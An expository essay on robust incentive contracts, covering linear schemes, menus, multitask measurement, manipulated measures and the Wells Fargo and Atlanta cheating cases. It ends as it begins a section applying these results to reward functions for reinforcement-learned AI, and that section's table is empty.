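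Drawing the share at random can't do better than the best single linear scheme, because the agent may hold a belief that limits what the designer keeps under any scheme. Suppose the agent thinks that moving from medium to high effort replaces a one-third chance of 0 with a one-third chance of 120. To justify the additional cost of 15, an outcome of 120 must pay at least 45. The designer, who expects high effort to produce exactly 120, keeps at most 75, and lower effort would leave even less. Rosenthal proves in this way that a single linear scheme is the best choice whenever the range of possible outcomes is wide enough compared with the range of expected outcomes.

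### Offering a menu instead

A designer might also let the agent choose from a menu of schemes, hoping that the choice will reveal what the agent can do. If the client could see the consultant's options and tailor the scheme to them, the guarantee would rise. But with a menu, the consultant chooses the scheme. Suppose the client offers either a one-third share or a bonus of 30 for any outcome of 60 or more. In the earlier example, the consultant who can adapt an old report will take the bonus, leaving the client with 20.

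Carroll proves that no menu guarantees more than the best single scheme. Let w₀ be the scheme the agent would pick from the menu if it had only the known actions. Suppose that w₀, offered alone, guarantees less than the menu does. Then there must be an unknown action that the agent prefers under w₀ and that leaves the designer with less than the menu's guarantee.

If the agent has the whole menu and this additional action, it will use the action, because no scheme on the menu lets it get more from the known actions than w₀ does. It may switch to another scheme, but only to one that pays it at least as much for the action. The action produces the same surplus as before, so the designer gets no more than under w₀, and therefore less than the menu was supposed to guarantee. This contradiction means that w₀ alone guarantees at least as much as the menu.

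Carroll didn't know whether the result would still hold if the designer drew a menu at random, but Kambhampati and colleagues show that it does. The agent picks one scheme from whichever menu is drawn, and every scheme earns the client at most 51 against the range of actions in the earlier table.

### Would a designer stick to the draw?

A client who draws a share of 0.43 has no reason to draw again if they expect the worst set of actions. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that every share in the draw earns the same against that set. But a client who thinks the interviews are the only option may want to redraw, because they would rather offer one ninth than anything higher, and they would discard a draw of 0.05. The consultant can ignore this, because the share is settled before the work starts.

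Kambhampati and colleagues consider the lottery simple in that the agent only ever receives a linear scheme and a single number, α\*, describes the whole lottery. But they also see a new complication, because the designer has to randomize over a continuous range of shares. Rosenthal thinks that a real designer may have practical reasons to use one scheme even where a more complex arrangement would guarantee more. One such reason is fairness, since a firm that used the full draw for all its consultants might pay one 2 per cent and another 43 per cent for the same job.

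## Use further knowledge, and recognise when a linear scheme is the wrong one

So far the client has known a few things the consultant can do and nothing about the rest. Most designers know more. They may know that good results always take effort, that the agent has another job offer, or how earlier agents responded to other schemes. Some of this knowledge only changes which share is best, but some makes another kind of scheme better than any share.

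### A minimum cost for results

The worst case for the one-third share was a free action worth 60 on average. Suppose the client knows that every action costs the consultant at least an eighteenth of its expected outcome, so an action worth 90 on average costs at least 5. An unknown action must now be worth at least 72 on average to match the consultant's net gain of 20 from the interviews, because the consultant would be paid 24 and bear a cost of at least 4. The one-third share therefore guarantees the client 48 instead of 40. The best share is now lower, at 0.28, and guarantees almost 49.

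Carroll proves that a linear scheme stays optimal under any such minimum cost, provided that it is convex, meaning that the minimum cost of one more unit never falls as output rises. The designer may also observe other variables besides the outcome and know a minimum cost that depends on all their averages. If the variables are z₁ to zₖ, some optimal scheme has the form

w = α₁z₁ + … + αₖzₖ + β

For example, a client who receives a recording of each interview, and knows that interviews take time, might pay a share of the outcome plus an amount per interview.

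One of the variables can be the square of the outcome. Suppose the designer knows that steady results cost the agent more than erratic ones with the same average, so that any action costs at least h(E[y]) − κVar(y), where h is a convex function and κ a positive constant. The variance equals E[y²] − E[y]², so this bound depends only on the averages of y and y². The best scheme is then linear in y and y², and so quadratic in the outcome. A designer who knows that the agent can reach a given average at lower cost by gambling therefore shouldn't assume that paying a fixed share of the outcome is best.

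The proof again separates two sets with a flat surface. One set contains every combination of average results and average pay that the original scheme can produce. The other contains the combinations where the pay, minus the minimum cost, is enough to tempt the agent but the designer is left with less than the guarantee. The sets can't overlap, or the guarantee would be false. Convexity ensures that the second set has no dents, so a flat surface fits between them, and that surface is the new scheme.

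Knowing about the agent's other offers doesn't change the scheme's form either. Suppose the consultant could earn 26 elsewhere but only 20 from a one-third share. The client could add a retainer of 6, which would lower the client's guarantee from 40 to 34. Raising the share to 0.4 would also give the consultant 26, but would guarantee the client 39, because the extra pay makes low outcomes less attractive to the consultant. Carroll shows that raising the share is always at least as good as adding a retainer.

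### Known averages, unknown odds

Dütting and colleagues consider a designer who knows the cost and average outcome of every action, but not how outcomes vary around the average. In the earlier example with three levels of effort, moderate effort averaged 4 and high effort 6, and the optimal scheme paid 3 for an outcome of 7 and nothing otherwise. If the averages were the same but every outcome were either 0 or 7, that scheme would give the agent an average of 12/7 − 1 = 0.71 after costs for moderate effort and 18/7 − 2 = 0.57 for high effort. The agent would choose moderate effort, leaving the designer with 2.3 instead of 3.5. Paying the agent half the outcome leaves the designer with 3 in both cases, because average pay under a linear scheme depends only on the average outcome.

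Zuo (2026), in *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*, gives a short proof that a linear scheme has the best guarantee here. Zuo draws a straight line through what any given scheme pays for the lowest and highest possible outcomes. If only those two outcomes occur, the line and the original scheme pay the same, so the designer earns the same from both. The designer earns that amount from the line whatever the odds, but may earn less from the original scheme.

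The result supports the linear form, but it doesn't justify raising the share from one ninth to one third, because this designer knows every possible action.

Zuo's main contribution is to extend the result to an agent who divides effort among several tasks, each with its own measure. There are then no longer just two extremes to draw a line through, so the proof takes a different route:

1. For each combination of average results, find the highest average pay that the scheme could give under any odds with those averages. On a graph, these values form a dome over the original scheme.
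2. Find the effort at which the height of the dome exceeds the cost of effort by the most.
3. At that point, a flat surface touches the dome from above, with slopes equal to the marginal costs of the tasks. As a scheme, this surface leads the agent to choose exactly that effort.
4. Pick odds under which that effort produces only results where the surface touches the original scheme. The two schemes then pay the same for that effort, and the original never pays more for any other, so the agent makes the same choice under both.
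5. The designer gets the same from both schemes in this case. The flat scheme earns that amount under all odds, so its guarantee is at least as high.

Zuo assumes that the marginal cost of effort keeps rising. The argument also applies when several principals share an agent, and all of them can improve their guarantees by switching to affine schemes. Zuo finds a stronger reason for affine pay in a team whose members don't know the odds either. If even one member's scheme isn't affine, the only equilibrium that holds under all possible odds is one where nobody makes an effort.

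### Learning from an earlier agent

A designer who hires repeatedly can learn what agents do. *Robust Contracts with Exploration* (Liu, 2022) models a designer who hires two agents in turn and sees the first agent's action, including its cost, before making the second an offer.

Suppose the client offers the first consultant one third, and the consultant turns out to have a free method worth 65 on average. The consultant then earns 21.7, which is more than 20, and the client keeps 43.3. If the second consultant has the same method, the client can pay next to nothing and keep almost all of the 65.

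How much the client learns depends on how the two consultants' options are related, and Liu studies three cases:

- If their options are unrelated, the client learns nothing and offers the same share again.
- If the second consultant can do everything the first could, and perhaps more, the client adds the observed action to the known ones and recalculates the share.
- If both have exactly the same options, the client also learns from what the first consultant didn't do. A consultant who did the interviews for a one-third share had nothing better to do at that share. The client can therefore repeat the offer and count on 60 instead of 40.

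Linear schemes give the best overall guarantee in all three cases. In the last one, the best plan starts with a linear scheme and stays linear, but a client who started with a nonlinear scheme might do best to keep it or adjust it slightly, because the observation reveals most about that scheme.

### Supervisors and teams

The agent may also be an organisation. For example, a client pays a consulting firm, which then decides how to pay the consultant who does the work. Walton and Carroll (2022), in *A General Framework for Robust Contracting Models*, assume no particular structure for the organisation and consider only how it might respond to each scheme. They find that linear schemes have the best guarantee if the possible responses meet two conditions.

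- Richness: if a scheme might lead to some distribution of outcomes, it might also lead to any other distribution with the same average outcome and at least as high average pay.
- Responsiveness: suppose a new scheme pays at least as much as the old one for everything the organisation might have done before, and no more for something it would not have done. Then the organisation still won't do that thing.

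Under Richness, the worst response to a scheme is the one with the lowest average outcome, because there the organisation can take the largest fraction of what it produces. A line from zero through that response's average outcome and pay gives at least as much as the old scheme for the responses that were possible before, and it doesn't make any lower average more rewarding. By Responsiveness, the organisation therefore won't fall below the old worst case. For the bonus of 30 for 60 or more, the worst response had an average outcome of 40 and pay of 20, so the line is a half share, as in Carroll's proof.

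Walton and Carroll apply the conditions to a client, a firm and a consultant. Both conditions hold if the firm knows everything the consultant can do. They also hold if the firm is unsure what the consultant can do and maximises its own guarantee, as long as it may know of actions that the client doesn't. But Responsiveness can fail if the firm knows only what the client knows.

In one example, a consultant can produce 75 at a cost of 32 or 105 at a cost of 50. The best linear scheme pays the consultant two thirds of the output. The client can do slightly better by paying the same amount as that scheme for 105 and nothing for any other output.

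| | Two-thirds share | 70 for an outcome of 105 only |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the firm aims for | 75 | 105 |
| Fraction of its pay that the firm passes on | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Consultant's assured payoff | 8 | 9.2 |
| Client's guarantee | 5 | 5.4 |

The two-thirds share never pays the firm less than the other scheme, yet it leaves the consultant worse off, because the firm settles for the easier target and passes on less. Carroll's proof requires that switching to a scheme that never pays less can't lower the agent's assured payoff. Walton and Carroll prove that such a failure of Responsiveness generally matters. Under a slightly stronger version of Richness, if Responsiveness fails between two schemes that a designer might sensibly use, a nonlinear scheme beats every linear one for some values of the outcomes.

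In *Robust Incentives for Teams*, Dai and Toikka (2022) study a designer who knows only some of the combinations of actions that team members can take. The best schemes align the members' interests with one another. If the team has to divide exactly what it produces, each member therefore gets a fixed share of the total. Linear schemes also give the best guarantee to an outside owner who keeps what is left. They don't eliminate free-riding, since two consultants who split a third of the outcome equally each get only a sixth of what their own effort adds. Dai and Toikka find that the designer can count on a positive payoff only if the known actions are productive enough.

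Kambhampati (2024), in *Robust performance evaluation of independent agents*, proves that even when the designer knows the members work independently of one another, robust schemes must generally link their pay. In symmetric cases where each member can only succeed or fail, each member's pay must rise with the other's performance.

### Agents who can try again

Carroll's consultant picks one action, and if it fails, the client gets nothing. Many agents can instead try an idea, see what it is worth, and move on to the next. *Robust Contracting for Sequential Search* (Durandard, Vaidya and Xu, 2025) studies an agent who examines projects one at a time, each at a cost, and hands in a single result. The designer knows only one of the projects.

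With this change, a bonus of 10 for a complete solution guarantees the client 80, the whole surplus from the interviews, if the consultant breaks ties in the client's favour. The same bonus guaranteed nothing when the consultant could abandon the interviews for a free long shot. A consultant who can search may still try the long shot first, but can do the interviews if it fails. A partial solution pays nothing, so finding one gives the consultant no reason to stop. The best linear scheme guarantees only 40, because a consultant with a free partial solution can already collect 20 and would gain nothing by continuing.

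If the known project has an uncertain result, the designer can find the right threshold r by solving

c = E[max(y − r, 0)]

and then pay the agent everything above r. Suppose the project costs 10 and produces 90 or nothing with equal probability. The threshold is 70, since half of 20 is 10. The scheme pays 20 for an outcome of 90 and guarantees the designer 35, again the whole surplus. Economists call this a debt contract, because the designer collects the first 70 like a lender and the agent keeps the rest.

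Other schemes do equally well in this model, such as paying half of everything above 50. Durandard and colleagues prove that a scheme is optimal exactly when its average pay under the known project equals the cost and it never pays more than the amount by which the outcome exceeds the project's surplus, which is 35 here. Every linear scheme with a positive share violates the second condition because it pays something for low outcomes.

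Carroll's proof fails here because it allows the final outcome to follow any distribution that pays the agent enough, including a long shot. An agent who can fall back on the known project after a long shot fails won't produce such a distribution. The danger is now that the agent ends the search early with a safe, mediocre result, which a linear scheme rewards. The choice of scheme should therefore depend on whether the agent can try again after a failure. If a deadline rules out a second attempt, Carroll's model fits better. If the agent can carry on, the scheme should pay nothing for poor results. The same rule applies when the designer knows of several projects, although it may then be impossible to guarantee the whole surplus.

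### Agents whose beliefs the designer doesn't know

In Rosenthal's model, the designer and the agent agree on the average outcome of each level of effort but may disagree on the odds of particular outcomes. In the earlier example, the three levels of effort cost 0, 5 and 20 and had average outcomes of 40, 80 and 120. Outcomes could reach 250, and a share of three eighths was best. Now suppose that no outcome can exceed 160, and that the designer believes each level of effort is certain to produce its average outcome.

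The share of three eighths still leaves the designer with 75, but paying the agent everything above 80 guarantees more:

- High effort is worth at least 40 − 20 = 20 to the agent, whatever it believes.
- Low effort is worth at most 20, and only to an agent who expects 160 one time in four and otherwise nothing.
- The agent is therefore willing to choose medium or high effort. The designer expects to keep 80 either way, from an outcome of 80 with no pay or an outcome of 120 with pay of 40.

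Rosenthal proves that some scheme of the form max(αy + β, 0) is always optimal in this setting. If β is negative, pay starts only above a threshold. Carroll's proof fails at the step that uses the agent's average pay to derive a minimum for the designer's average payoff, because the agent and designer now calculate averages with different probabilities. In the example, an agent might expect medium effort to pay 40 while the designer expects it to pay nothing.

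The threshold scheme loses its advantage if outcomes can reach 250. An agent might then believe that low effort has a 16 per cent chance of producing 250. Low effort would seem to be worth 27 under the threshold scheme, more than the 20 that high effort might bring. Rosenthal proves that the range is wide enough for a linear scheme to be best whenever the possible outcomes extend beyond the averages, in both directions, by at least about 1.6 times the gap between the lowest and highest average.

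### Past results without costs

A firm often has good records of what its staff produced under past pay schemes, but doesn't know how much effort the work took. Antic and Georgiadis (2022), in *Robust Contracts*, ask what such a firm can guarantee itself. They assume that the staff always chose the action that was best for them and still have the same options.

Suppose the client has only ever paid one third, and consultants have always delivered 90. The client can infer that the work costs them at most 30. If the client paid less than 30 for a complete solution, the payment might not cover that cost, and the consultants might do nothing. If the client paid more, the consultants might do the same work for more money. So the client should keep the existing scheme, which is sure to leave the client 60. Antic and Georgiadis prove that this holds for any single scheme in past use, whatever its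 shape. Carroll's method can't be used here, because its first step is to calculate the agent's assured payoff, which requires knowing a cost.

Even a rough upper limit on the cost can justify the linear scheme again, if the limit is low enough. In this example, the client would need to know that the work costs no more than about 3 before a new share could guarantee more than 60.

With records from two past schemes, the best guarantee comes either from the more profitable one or from a mixture of one of them with the scheme that gives the agent the whole outcome. If both past schemes were linear, a mixture never gives a better guarantee than the more profitable scheme. *Data-Driven Contract Design* (Burkett and Rosenthal, 2024) studies essentially the same problem.

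Antic and Georgiadis tried their method on an online experiment by DellaVigna and Pope, in which people alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes to score points. Each group had 532 to 566 people.

| Pay, on top of a participation fee | Average points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,521 |
| 0.001 cents per point | 1,883 |
| 0.01 cents per point | 2,029 |
| 0.04 cents per point | 2,132 |
| 0.10 cents per point | 2,175 |
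| 40 cents for reaching 2,000 points | 2,136 |
| 80 cents for reaching 2,000 points | 2,187 |

Antic and Georgiadis took each of the 127 possible selections from these seven schemes as the firm's past experience and searched for a new scheme with a higher guarantee, using a range of values for a point. They never found one, so the most profitable scheme already tried was always best. They think this may explain why firms are reluctant to experiment with pay.

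That explanation is plausible, but the result is weak evidence that the old schemes are good. The firm in this model considers only the guarantee for the next round, so it ignores what it might learn from a trial. A firm that expects to keep hiring has more reason to experiment, as Liu's example with the free method showed. The calculation also treats everyone in a group as identical, and Antic and Georgiadis expect that allowing for differences would favour the old schemes even more.

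### Small variations on known actions

Carroll's theorem doesn't cover a designer who can rule out every unknown action except close variants of the known ones. A nonlinear scheme can do better in that case, as the example with three levels of effort shows. Suppose any unknown action differs from a known one by at most 0.01 in its cost and in the probability of each outcome. The designer can raise the payment for an outcome of 7 from 3 to 3.2. High effort then gives the agent 0.67, and no variant of moderate effort gives more than 0.65. The agent therefore chooses high effort or a close variant of it, and the designer is sure of at least 3.3. No linear scheme can guarantee more than 3, because that is the most a linear scheme earns the designer when the agent has only the known actions.

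A bonus works worst when an agent can earn it with little effort while producing little else. A designer who knows that no such action exists should start from the textbook scheme and add a small margin for error. Few designers can be this sure. A factory owner who has run the same machine for years may know that its operators can only vary the speed a little, but a client who hires a consultant for new ideas is paying for actions that differ from the known ones.

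Some designers have partial knowledge of the unknown actions, such as a minimum level of performance that all of them meet. Antic and Georgiadis report that in one such model, by Antic, the best schemes mix debt and equity, so the agent gets less for low outcomes than under a plain share.

### Fees and theft

If the consultant can pay the client in advance, limited liability matters less. The client can then combine a share with an entry fee. Together, Carroll's results for a different floor on pay and for outside offers give the best combination. The table assumes that the consultant would otherwise earn nothing.

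| Largest fee the consultant can pay | Best share | Client's guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 40 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 60 |
| 40 | 0.56 | 72 |
| 80 | 1 | 80 |

The first 20 of the fee takes back the consultant's surplus. To charge more, the client has to raise the consultant's share so that the fee is still acceptable. A fee of 80 amounts to the outright sale described earlier. The proof for linear schemes relied on the rule that pay for an outcome of zero can't be negative, which is why a negative constant can do better without that rule.

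The opposite problem arises when a harmful action benefits the agent directly, and the guarantee shrinks as this private benefit grows. In Carroll's model, a private benefit of up to b has the same effect as adding b to the cost of every known action, because the scheme has to compete with it. The best guarantee from the interviews is then (√90 − √(10 + b))², which falls to zero when b is 80.

No cleverer scheme can get around this limit. Suppose the consultant could sell the client's customer list to a rival for 80. Even if the client handed over the entire outcome of 90, the interviews would bring the consultant only 80 after costs, so the theft pays better under any scheme that leaves the client something. Because the client has only the outcome to offer, it must deal with the theft directly, for example by restricting access to the list or by making a thief likely to be caught and punished.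 Once such measures bring the possible gain from theft well below 80, giving the consultant a share of the outcome can again guarantee the client something.

### Which form fits which knowledge

| What the designer knows or can do | Scheme with the best guarantee | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Some actions and their costs | Linear | Carroll |
| Also a minimum cost for each average outcome | Linear | Carroll |
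| A minimum cost that depends on several observed variables | Linear in those variables, plus a constant | Carroll |
| Every action's cost and average outcome, but not the odds | Linear, with a share that needs no margin for unknown actions | Dütting and colleagues; Zuo |
| What an earlier agent did under a linear scheme | Linear | Liu |
| Some of a team's joint actions | A fixed share of the total for each member | Dai and Toikka |
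| The agent works for a supervisor who knows no more than the designer | Sometimes nonlinear | Walton and Carroll |
| One project of an agent who can keep searching | Nothing for low outcomes, then part or all of the excess | Durandard and colleagues |
| Average outcomes, but not the agent's beliefs about the odds | max(αy + β, 0), or linear if outcomes can vary widely | Rosenthal |
| Responses to past schemes, but no costs | The most profitable past scheme, or a mixture that includes the full outcome | Antic and Georgiadis |
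| Unknown actions are close variants of known ones | Often nonlinear and fitted to the known actions | Carroll |
| The agent can pay a large enough fee in advance | The whole outcome in return for the fee | Carroll |
| A harmful action may bring the agent as much as the known surplus | No scheme guarantees anything | Carroll |

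## Check that the measured outcome is the outcome wanted

Carroll assumes that the scheme measures what the client wants. A client who pays a consultant one third of the outcome is guaranteed 40 only if this assumption holds. Even when the designer observes several variables, Carroll requires the outcome to be one of them.

Suppose the client can't tell what a solution is worth until long after paying for it, and so pays the consultant one third of the savings projected in the final report. If the consultant does the interviews, the report projects savings of 90, which turn out to be real. But the consultant can also make the figures up, which the client hasn't thought of. This costs nothing and gives the same measured outcome of 90, but saves the client nothing. The consultant nets 30 this way instead of 20, so the consultant makes the figures up and the client ends up with −30.

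The consultant still won't accept less than 20, so the measured outcome still averages at least 60, but a measured 60 may now be worth nothing to the client.

Changing the scheme doesn't help. Under a share α, the consultant gets 90α by making up the figures and 90α − 10 by doing the interviews, so making them up is better for the consultant at every positive share. A nonlinear scheme has the same problem, since any payment that covers the cost of honest work also goes to a consultant who fakes the result. The best the client can guarantee is zero, by paying nothing. The consultant needed a private benefit of 80 to defeat every scheme in the earlier example of theft, but needs none here because the client's payment makes the fraud worthwhile.

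### How much error the guarantee can absorb

The client can still guarantee something if the measure can only be wrong by a limited amount. The two calculations below extend the consulting example and are not in Carroll's paper.

Suppose first that, whatever the consultant does, the true outcome is on average at most d below the measured one. The measured outcome still averages at least 60, and the client still pays out a third of it, so the client is guaranteed an average of at least 40 − d. If projections are on average at most 15 too high, for example, the guarantee is at least 25. The same d is subtracted under every share, so one third is still the best share.

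Now suppose instead that the true outcome is at least a fraction ρ of the measured one. For each measured unit, the client receives at least ρ and pays 1/3. If ρ is above one third, the guarantee is

60(ρ − 1/3)

This kind of error does change the best share, which becomes √ρ times one third and guarantees (√(90ρ) − √10)².

| Smallest possible ρ | Guarantee from a one-third share | Best share | Guarantee from the best share |
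|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.33 | 40 |
| 2/3 | 20 | 0.27 | 21 |
| 1/2 | 10 | 0.24 | 12.6 |
| 1/4 | −7.5 | 0.17 | 2.5 |

Lowering the share makes little difference until ρ is close to one third. At that point it can prevent a loss, but most of the guarantee is already gone.

It is hard to know d or ρ because the limit has to hold for every action, including those the client hasn't imagined. A client whose last hundred consultants all reported honestly has good evidence about those consultants' actions, but very little about what a consultant who decided to make up the figures could do.

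### Effort that raises only the measure

Faking a result usually has some downside for the agent, even if it is only a bad conscience. Holmström describes an agent who can put effort e₁ into real work and effort e₂ into manipulating the measure. The measure is e₁ + e₂, but the designer values only e₁. Suppose the agent's cost of effort is e₁²/2 + e₂²/2.

1. Under a share α, the agent maximises α(e₁ + e₂) − e₁²/2 − e₂²/2, and so chooses e₁ = e₂ = α.
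2. The surplus is the value of the real work minus both costs, α − α²/2 − α²/2 = α − α².
3. The best share is therefore one half, which gives a surplus of 1/4.

If the agent couldn't manipulate the measure, a share of 1 would give a surplus of 1/2. With manipulation, a share of 1 still leads to the ideal amount of real work, but the cost of the manipulation uses up the whole surplus. These figures hold if the two parties can divide the surplus with a fixed payment in either direction. If the agent can't pay the designer, the designer keeps α − 2α², where α is the share. The most the designer can keep is 1/8, at a share of 1/4.

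The reward can be stronger when manipulation is harder. If the cost of manipulation triples to 3e₂²/2, the best share rises to 3/4 and the surplus to 3/8. As this cost falls towards zero, so do the best share and the surplus, as with the made-up projections.

An agent can also exploit a measure without faking anything. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) shows that a scheme based on something other than the designer's objective generally falls short of the ideal, even when the agent is risk-neutral. In Baker's model, the agent learns something about the circumstances before acting, and works hardest where effort raises the measure most.

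For example, suppose a technician's effort is worth 1 per unit to every customer, but only half the customers answer the survey that determines the technician's pay. The firm counts each answer twice, so the measure is right on average. A technician who can tell which customers will answer will still ignore the rest. If effort e for a customer costs e²/2, the best share is again one half, and the surplus is again 1/4 per customer out of a possible 1/2.

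With quadratic costs like these, a single formula covers both examples. Let one unit of e₁ add p₁ to what the designer wants and g₁ to the measure, and let p₂ and g₂ be the same for e₂. The best share then achieves this fraction of the possible surplus:

(p₁g₁ + p₂g₂)² / [(p₁² + p₂²)(g₁² + g₂²)]

The fraction is 1 if the measure weights the two activities in the same proportion as the designer does, and 0 if the measure rises only with activities the designer doesn't value. Multiplying the measure by a constant doesn't matter, since the designer can adjust the share.

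Baker's *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) treats this distortion and the risk to the agent as the two properties that determine a measure's value. A designer may have to trade one against the other. In the example with e₁ and e₂, if a measure were impossible to manipulate but noisy enough that rσ² = 1, the best share would also be one half and the surplus 1/4. Precision is therefore a poor reason to choose a measure that the agent can easily manipulate.

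### When no reward is best

In the manipulation example, a small share always helps because at first the gain from real work exceeds the cost of manipulation. But when tasks compete for an agent's time, even a small reward can do harm. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) illustrates this with teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. The tests cover basic skills but not curiosity, creative thinking or good writing.

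Let t₁ be the effort that goes into the tested skills and t₂ the effort that goes into the others. The teacher devotes some effort to t₂ without being paid for it. Holmström and Milgrom derive the best share for the test results:

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the values of one more unit of each kind of effort. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how fast the marginal cost of each kind rises as the teacher does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much one more unit of either raises the marginal cost of the other. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of t₂ that the teacher gives up for each additional unit of t₁. The numerator is therefore the value of better test results minus the value of the other effort they displace. The denominator adjusts for risk and equals 1 for a risk-neutral teacher.

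Suppose a risk-neutral teacher teaches half a unit less writing for each additional unit of test preparation. If a unit of each is worth 1, the best share is one half. If a unit of writing is worth 2, the best share is zero. Above 2, the formula gives a negative share, which would penalise good results. But a teacher can always lower the results without effort, so Holmström and Milgrom conclude that the best scheme may then ignore the results, even if the test is perfectly accurate. If the two kinds of teaching make each other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the share should be higher than for the tested skills alone.

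They also describe a case in which a fixed wage is always best. A homeowner can measure how quickly a contractor finishes but not how careful the contractor is, and a job done with no care is worthless. The contractor is happy to work a certain number of hours for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how those hours are divided between speed and care, so the homeowner can ask for the best combination. Any bonus for speed, however small, makes the contractor put all the hours into speed. A penalty for speed would make the contractor neglect speed completely and also work less.

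Holmström and Milgrom use this to explain why clauses that reward timely completion are common in commercial construction but rare in home remodelling. Commercial buyers can specify and check quality more easily, so they can reward speed more safely. Holmström and Milgrom add that the clauses may also be rare in remodelling because homeowners often change their plans midway, which would void the clauses.

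The case for a fixed wage depends on the agent being willing to do some useful work without a reward. Carroll's consultant won't work unrewarded, so a share of zero guarantees the client nothing. The contractor example also relies on the extreme assumption that an hour spent on speed is as tiring as an hour spent on care. If the contractor took some pride in careful work, a small bonus for speed might do no harm.

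### Wells Fargo and the Atlanta schools

Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), commissioned by the bank's independent directors, describes the bonuses behind the false accounts. In early 2012, a branch banker could earn $250 a quarter by averaging about nine qualifying sales a day, $500 by averaging about 11, and $800 by averaging 13. Thresholds like these create the timing problems described earlier, but a flat payment per account would also have rewarded false accounts.

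The bank did check the quality of its sales by tracking what proportion of new checking and savings accounts customers put money into, since an empty account suggested that the customer hadn't wanted it. This proportion fell from about 90 per cent in 2005 to below 80 per cent in 2012. From 2010, district managers risked a smaller bonus if the proportion in their district was below 85 per cent.

Some employees then manipulated this measure too, by moving customers' money into new accounts, sometimes ones the customers hadn't authorised, to make it look as if the customers had made a deposit. A review of accounts opened between May 2011 and July 2015 identified about 1.5 million that may have been funded this way. Other employees entered false telephone numbers so that the bank's satisfaction surveys wouldn't reach customers. The head of the Arizona region told a district manager to keep stores'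 funded-account rate above 87.5 per cent, but warned of "the opportunity costs of 100% funded accounts".

A designer who used the proportion of funded accounts to estimate ρ would therefore have overestimated ρ. The proportion became less reliable once employees' pay depended on it, because they then had a reason to raise it.

Wells Fargo's internal investigators counted 63 cases of manipulated sales in 2000 and expected 680 in 2004. The bank eventually dismissed about 5,300 employees. According to the Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*, the bank admitted that pressure to meet sales goals had led thousands of employees to provide millions of accounts or products under false pretences or without consent.

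The Wells Fargo directors blamed this pressure more than the bonuses. Employees who had broken the rules seldom mentioned bonuses but often said they feared missing their goals. The directors concede this may be partly self-serving, and the 1,341 case files their lawyers read weren't a random sample. But sales figures also affected performance reviews and promotions, so lowering the bonuses alone would probably have left much of the incentive in place. A designer should count everything that depends on the measure as part of the scheme.

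Wells Fargo abolished its sales goals in 2016. By then customers were putting money into more than 95 per cent of new accounts. But the bank had been slowing the growth of its goals and checking sales more closely since 2013, so these figures can't show which change mattered most.

In Atlanta, state investigators found cheating on a 2009 test in 44 of the 56 schools they examined. They named 178 teachers and principals as having cheated, 82 of whom confessed (Office of the Governor of Georgia, 2011). Holmström adds that 11 teachers were convicted of racketeering in 2015. Fear was again a motive. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2011) quotes a teacher who said she cheated because she expected retaliation if she didn't.

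Holmström thinks teaching to the test is a bigger problem with such tests than cheating. It is also harder to detect. The Atlanta investigators could examine erasures on the answer sheets, but when a teacher drops creative writing to practise for the test, the students' answers and scores are real.

These are two notorious scandals, so they don't show how often rewards go wrong this way. Holmström also mentions two companies that used strong piece rates successfully, the windscreen repairer Safelite and the welding equipment maker Lincoln Electric. Both had to reorganise their work to avoid such problems.

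### What firms use instead of stronger rewards

Most employees receive fixed pay. Holmström argues that firms can use weak incentives because they have other ways to influence what employees do, such as deciding which tasks they may work on.

Holmström and Milgrom show how such restrictions should depend on the strength of the reward. Suppose an hour of an employee's work is worth 1 to the firm, and t hours of some private activity during the working day are worth 1.5t − t²/2 to the employee. If the employee receives a 0.8 share of the value of their work, they spend 0.7 hours on the activity. This is worth about 0.8 to them and costs the firm 0.7 in lost work, so the firm should allow it and can offer lower fixed pay in return. If the share is 0.2, they spend 1.3 hours on it, which is worth only about 1.1 to them and costs 1.3 in lost work, so the firm should ban it. In this example, the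 firm should allow the activity if the share is above one half and ban it if the share is below.

This may explain a pattern that Anderson and Schmittlein found among electronics firms in the 1980s. Independent sales representatives worked entirely on commission and could sell other manufacturers' products. Employees earned fixed wages and could sell only their employer's products. Firms tended to use employees where each person's sales were hard to measure or tasks other than selling mattered.

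A firm can also divide the work so that easily measured tasks don't draw effort away from the rest. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, one of two equally able people should do everything that is hard to measure, for a weak reward, and the other should do everything that is easy to measure, for a strong one. A school could do this by having some teachers specialise in the skills that tests don't cover. But a firm often can't separate the tasks, since the person who makes a product determines both its quantity and its quality.

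Transferring ownership can make a measure unnecessary. Holmström and Milgrom report that fast-food franchisees paid at most 10 per cent of their sales to the chain, while managers of company-owned restaurants usually had no explicit incentives. A franchisee who neglects the restaurant bears the loss in its long-term value, so a strong reward for current sales is less dangerous. Likewise, a consultant who could afford to buy the whole project would gain nothing by exaggerating the savings.

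Firms also add measures, including a supervisor's judgement. A subjective bonus requires trust, because the firm can refuse to pay it and claim the work was poor. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, found that better objective measures sometimes make it worthwhile to rely more on subjective ones. The better objective measures make the continuing relationship more valuable, so the firm has less reason to withhold the bonus.

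An audit can restore part of the consulting client's guarantee. Suppose it exposes any false projection with probability q, and the client pays nothing for an exposed projection. If q is one half, a consultant with a one-third share earns 15 on average from made-up figures, less than the 20 from the interviews. The worst free action that the consultant would still accept produces a real complete solution one time in three and made-up figures otherwise. On average, the consultant then earns 20 and the client is left with 10. For any q above one third, the same calculation gives a guarantee of 70 − 30/q, which is positive only if the audit catches more than three in seven false projections.

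With this audit, a larger share is safer. If q is one half, a half share guarantees 15 instead of 10. Faking the result saves the consultant 10 under either share, but the consultant loses more by getting caught when the share is larger. So a designer who can inspect the work may do better with a strong reward and frequent audits than with a weak reward. As with d and ρ, though, the client has to know how well the audit would catch a kind of fraud that nobody has tried yet.

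## Carry the results over to the reward function of a learned agent

Many of the results so far depend on the designer having to pay the agent, but an engineer who trains an AI system by reinforcement learning pays nobody. This table goes through the economic model term by term.

| In the economic model | In training | What changes |
|---|---|---|
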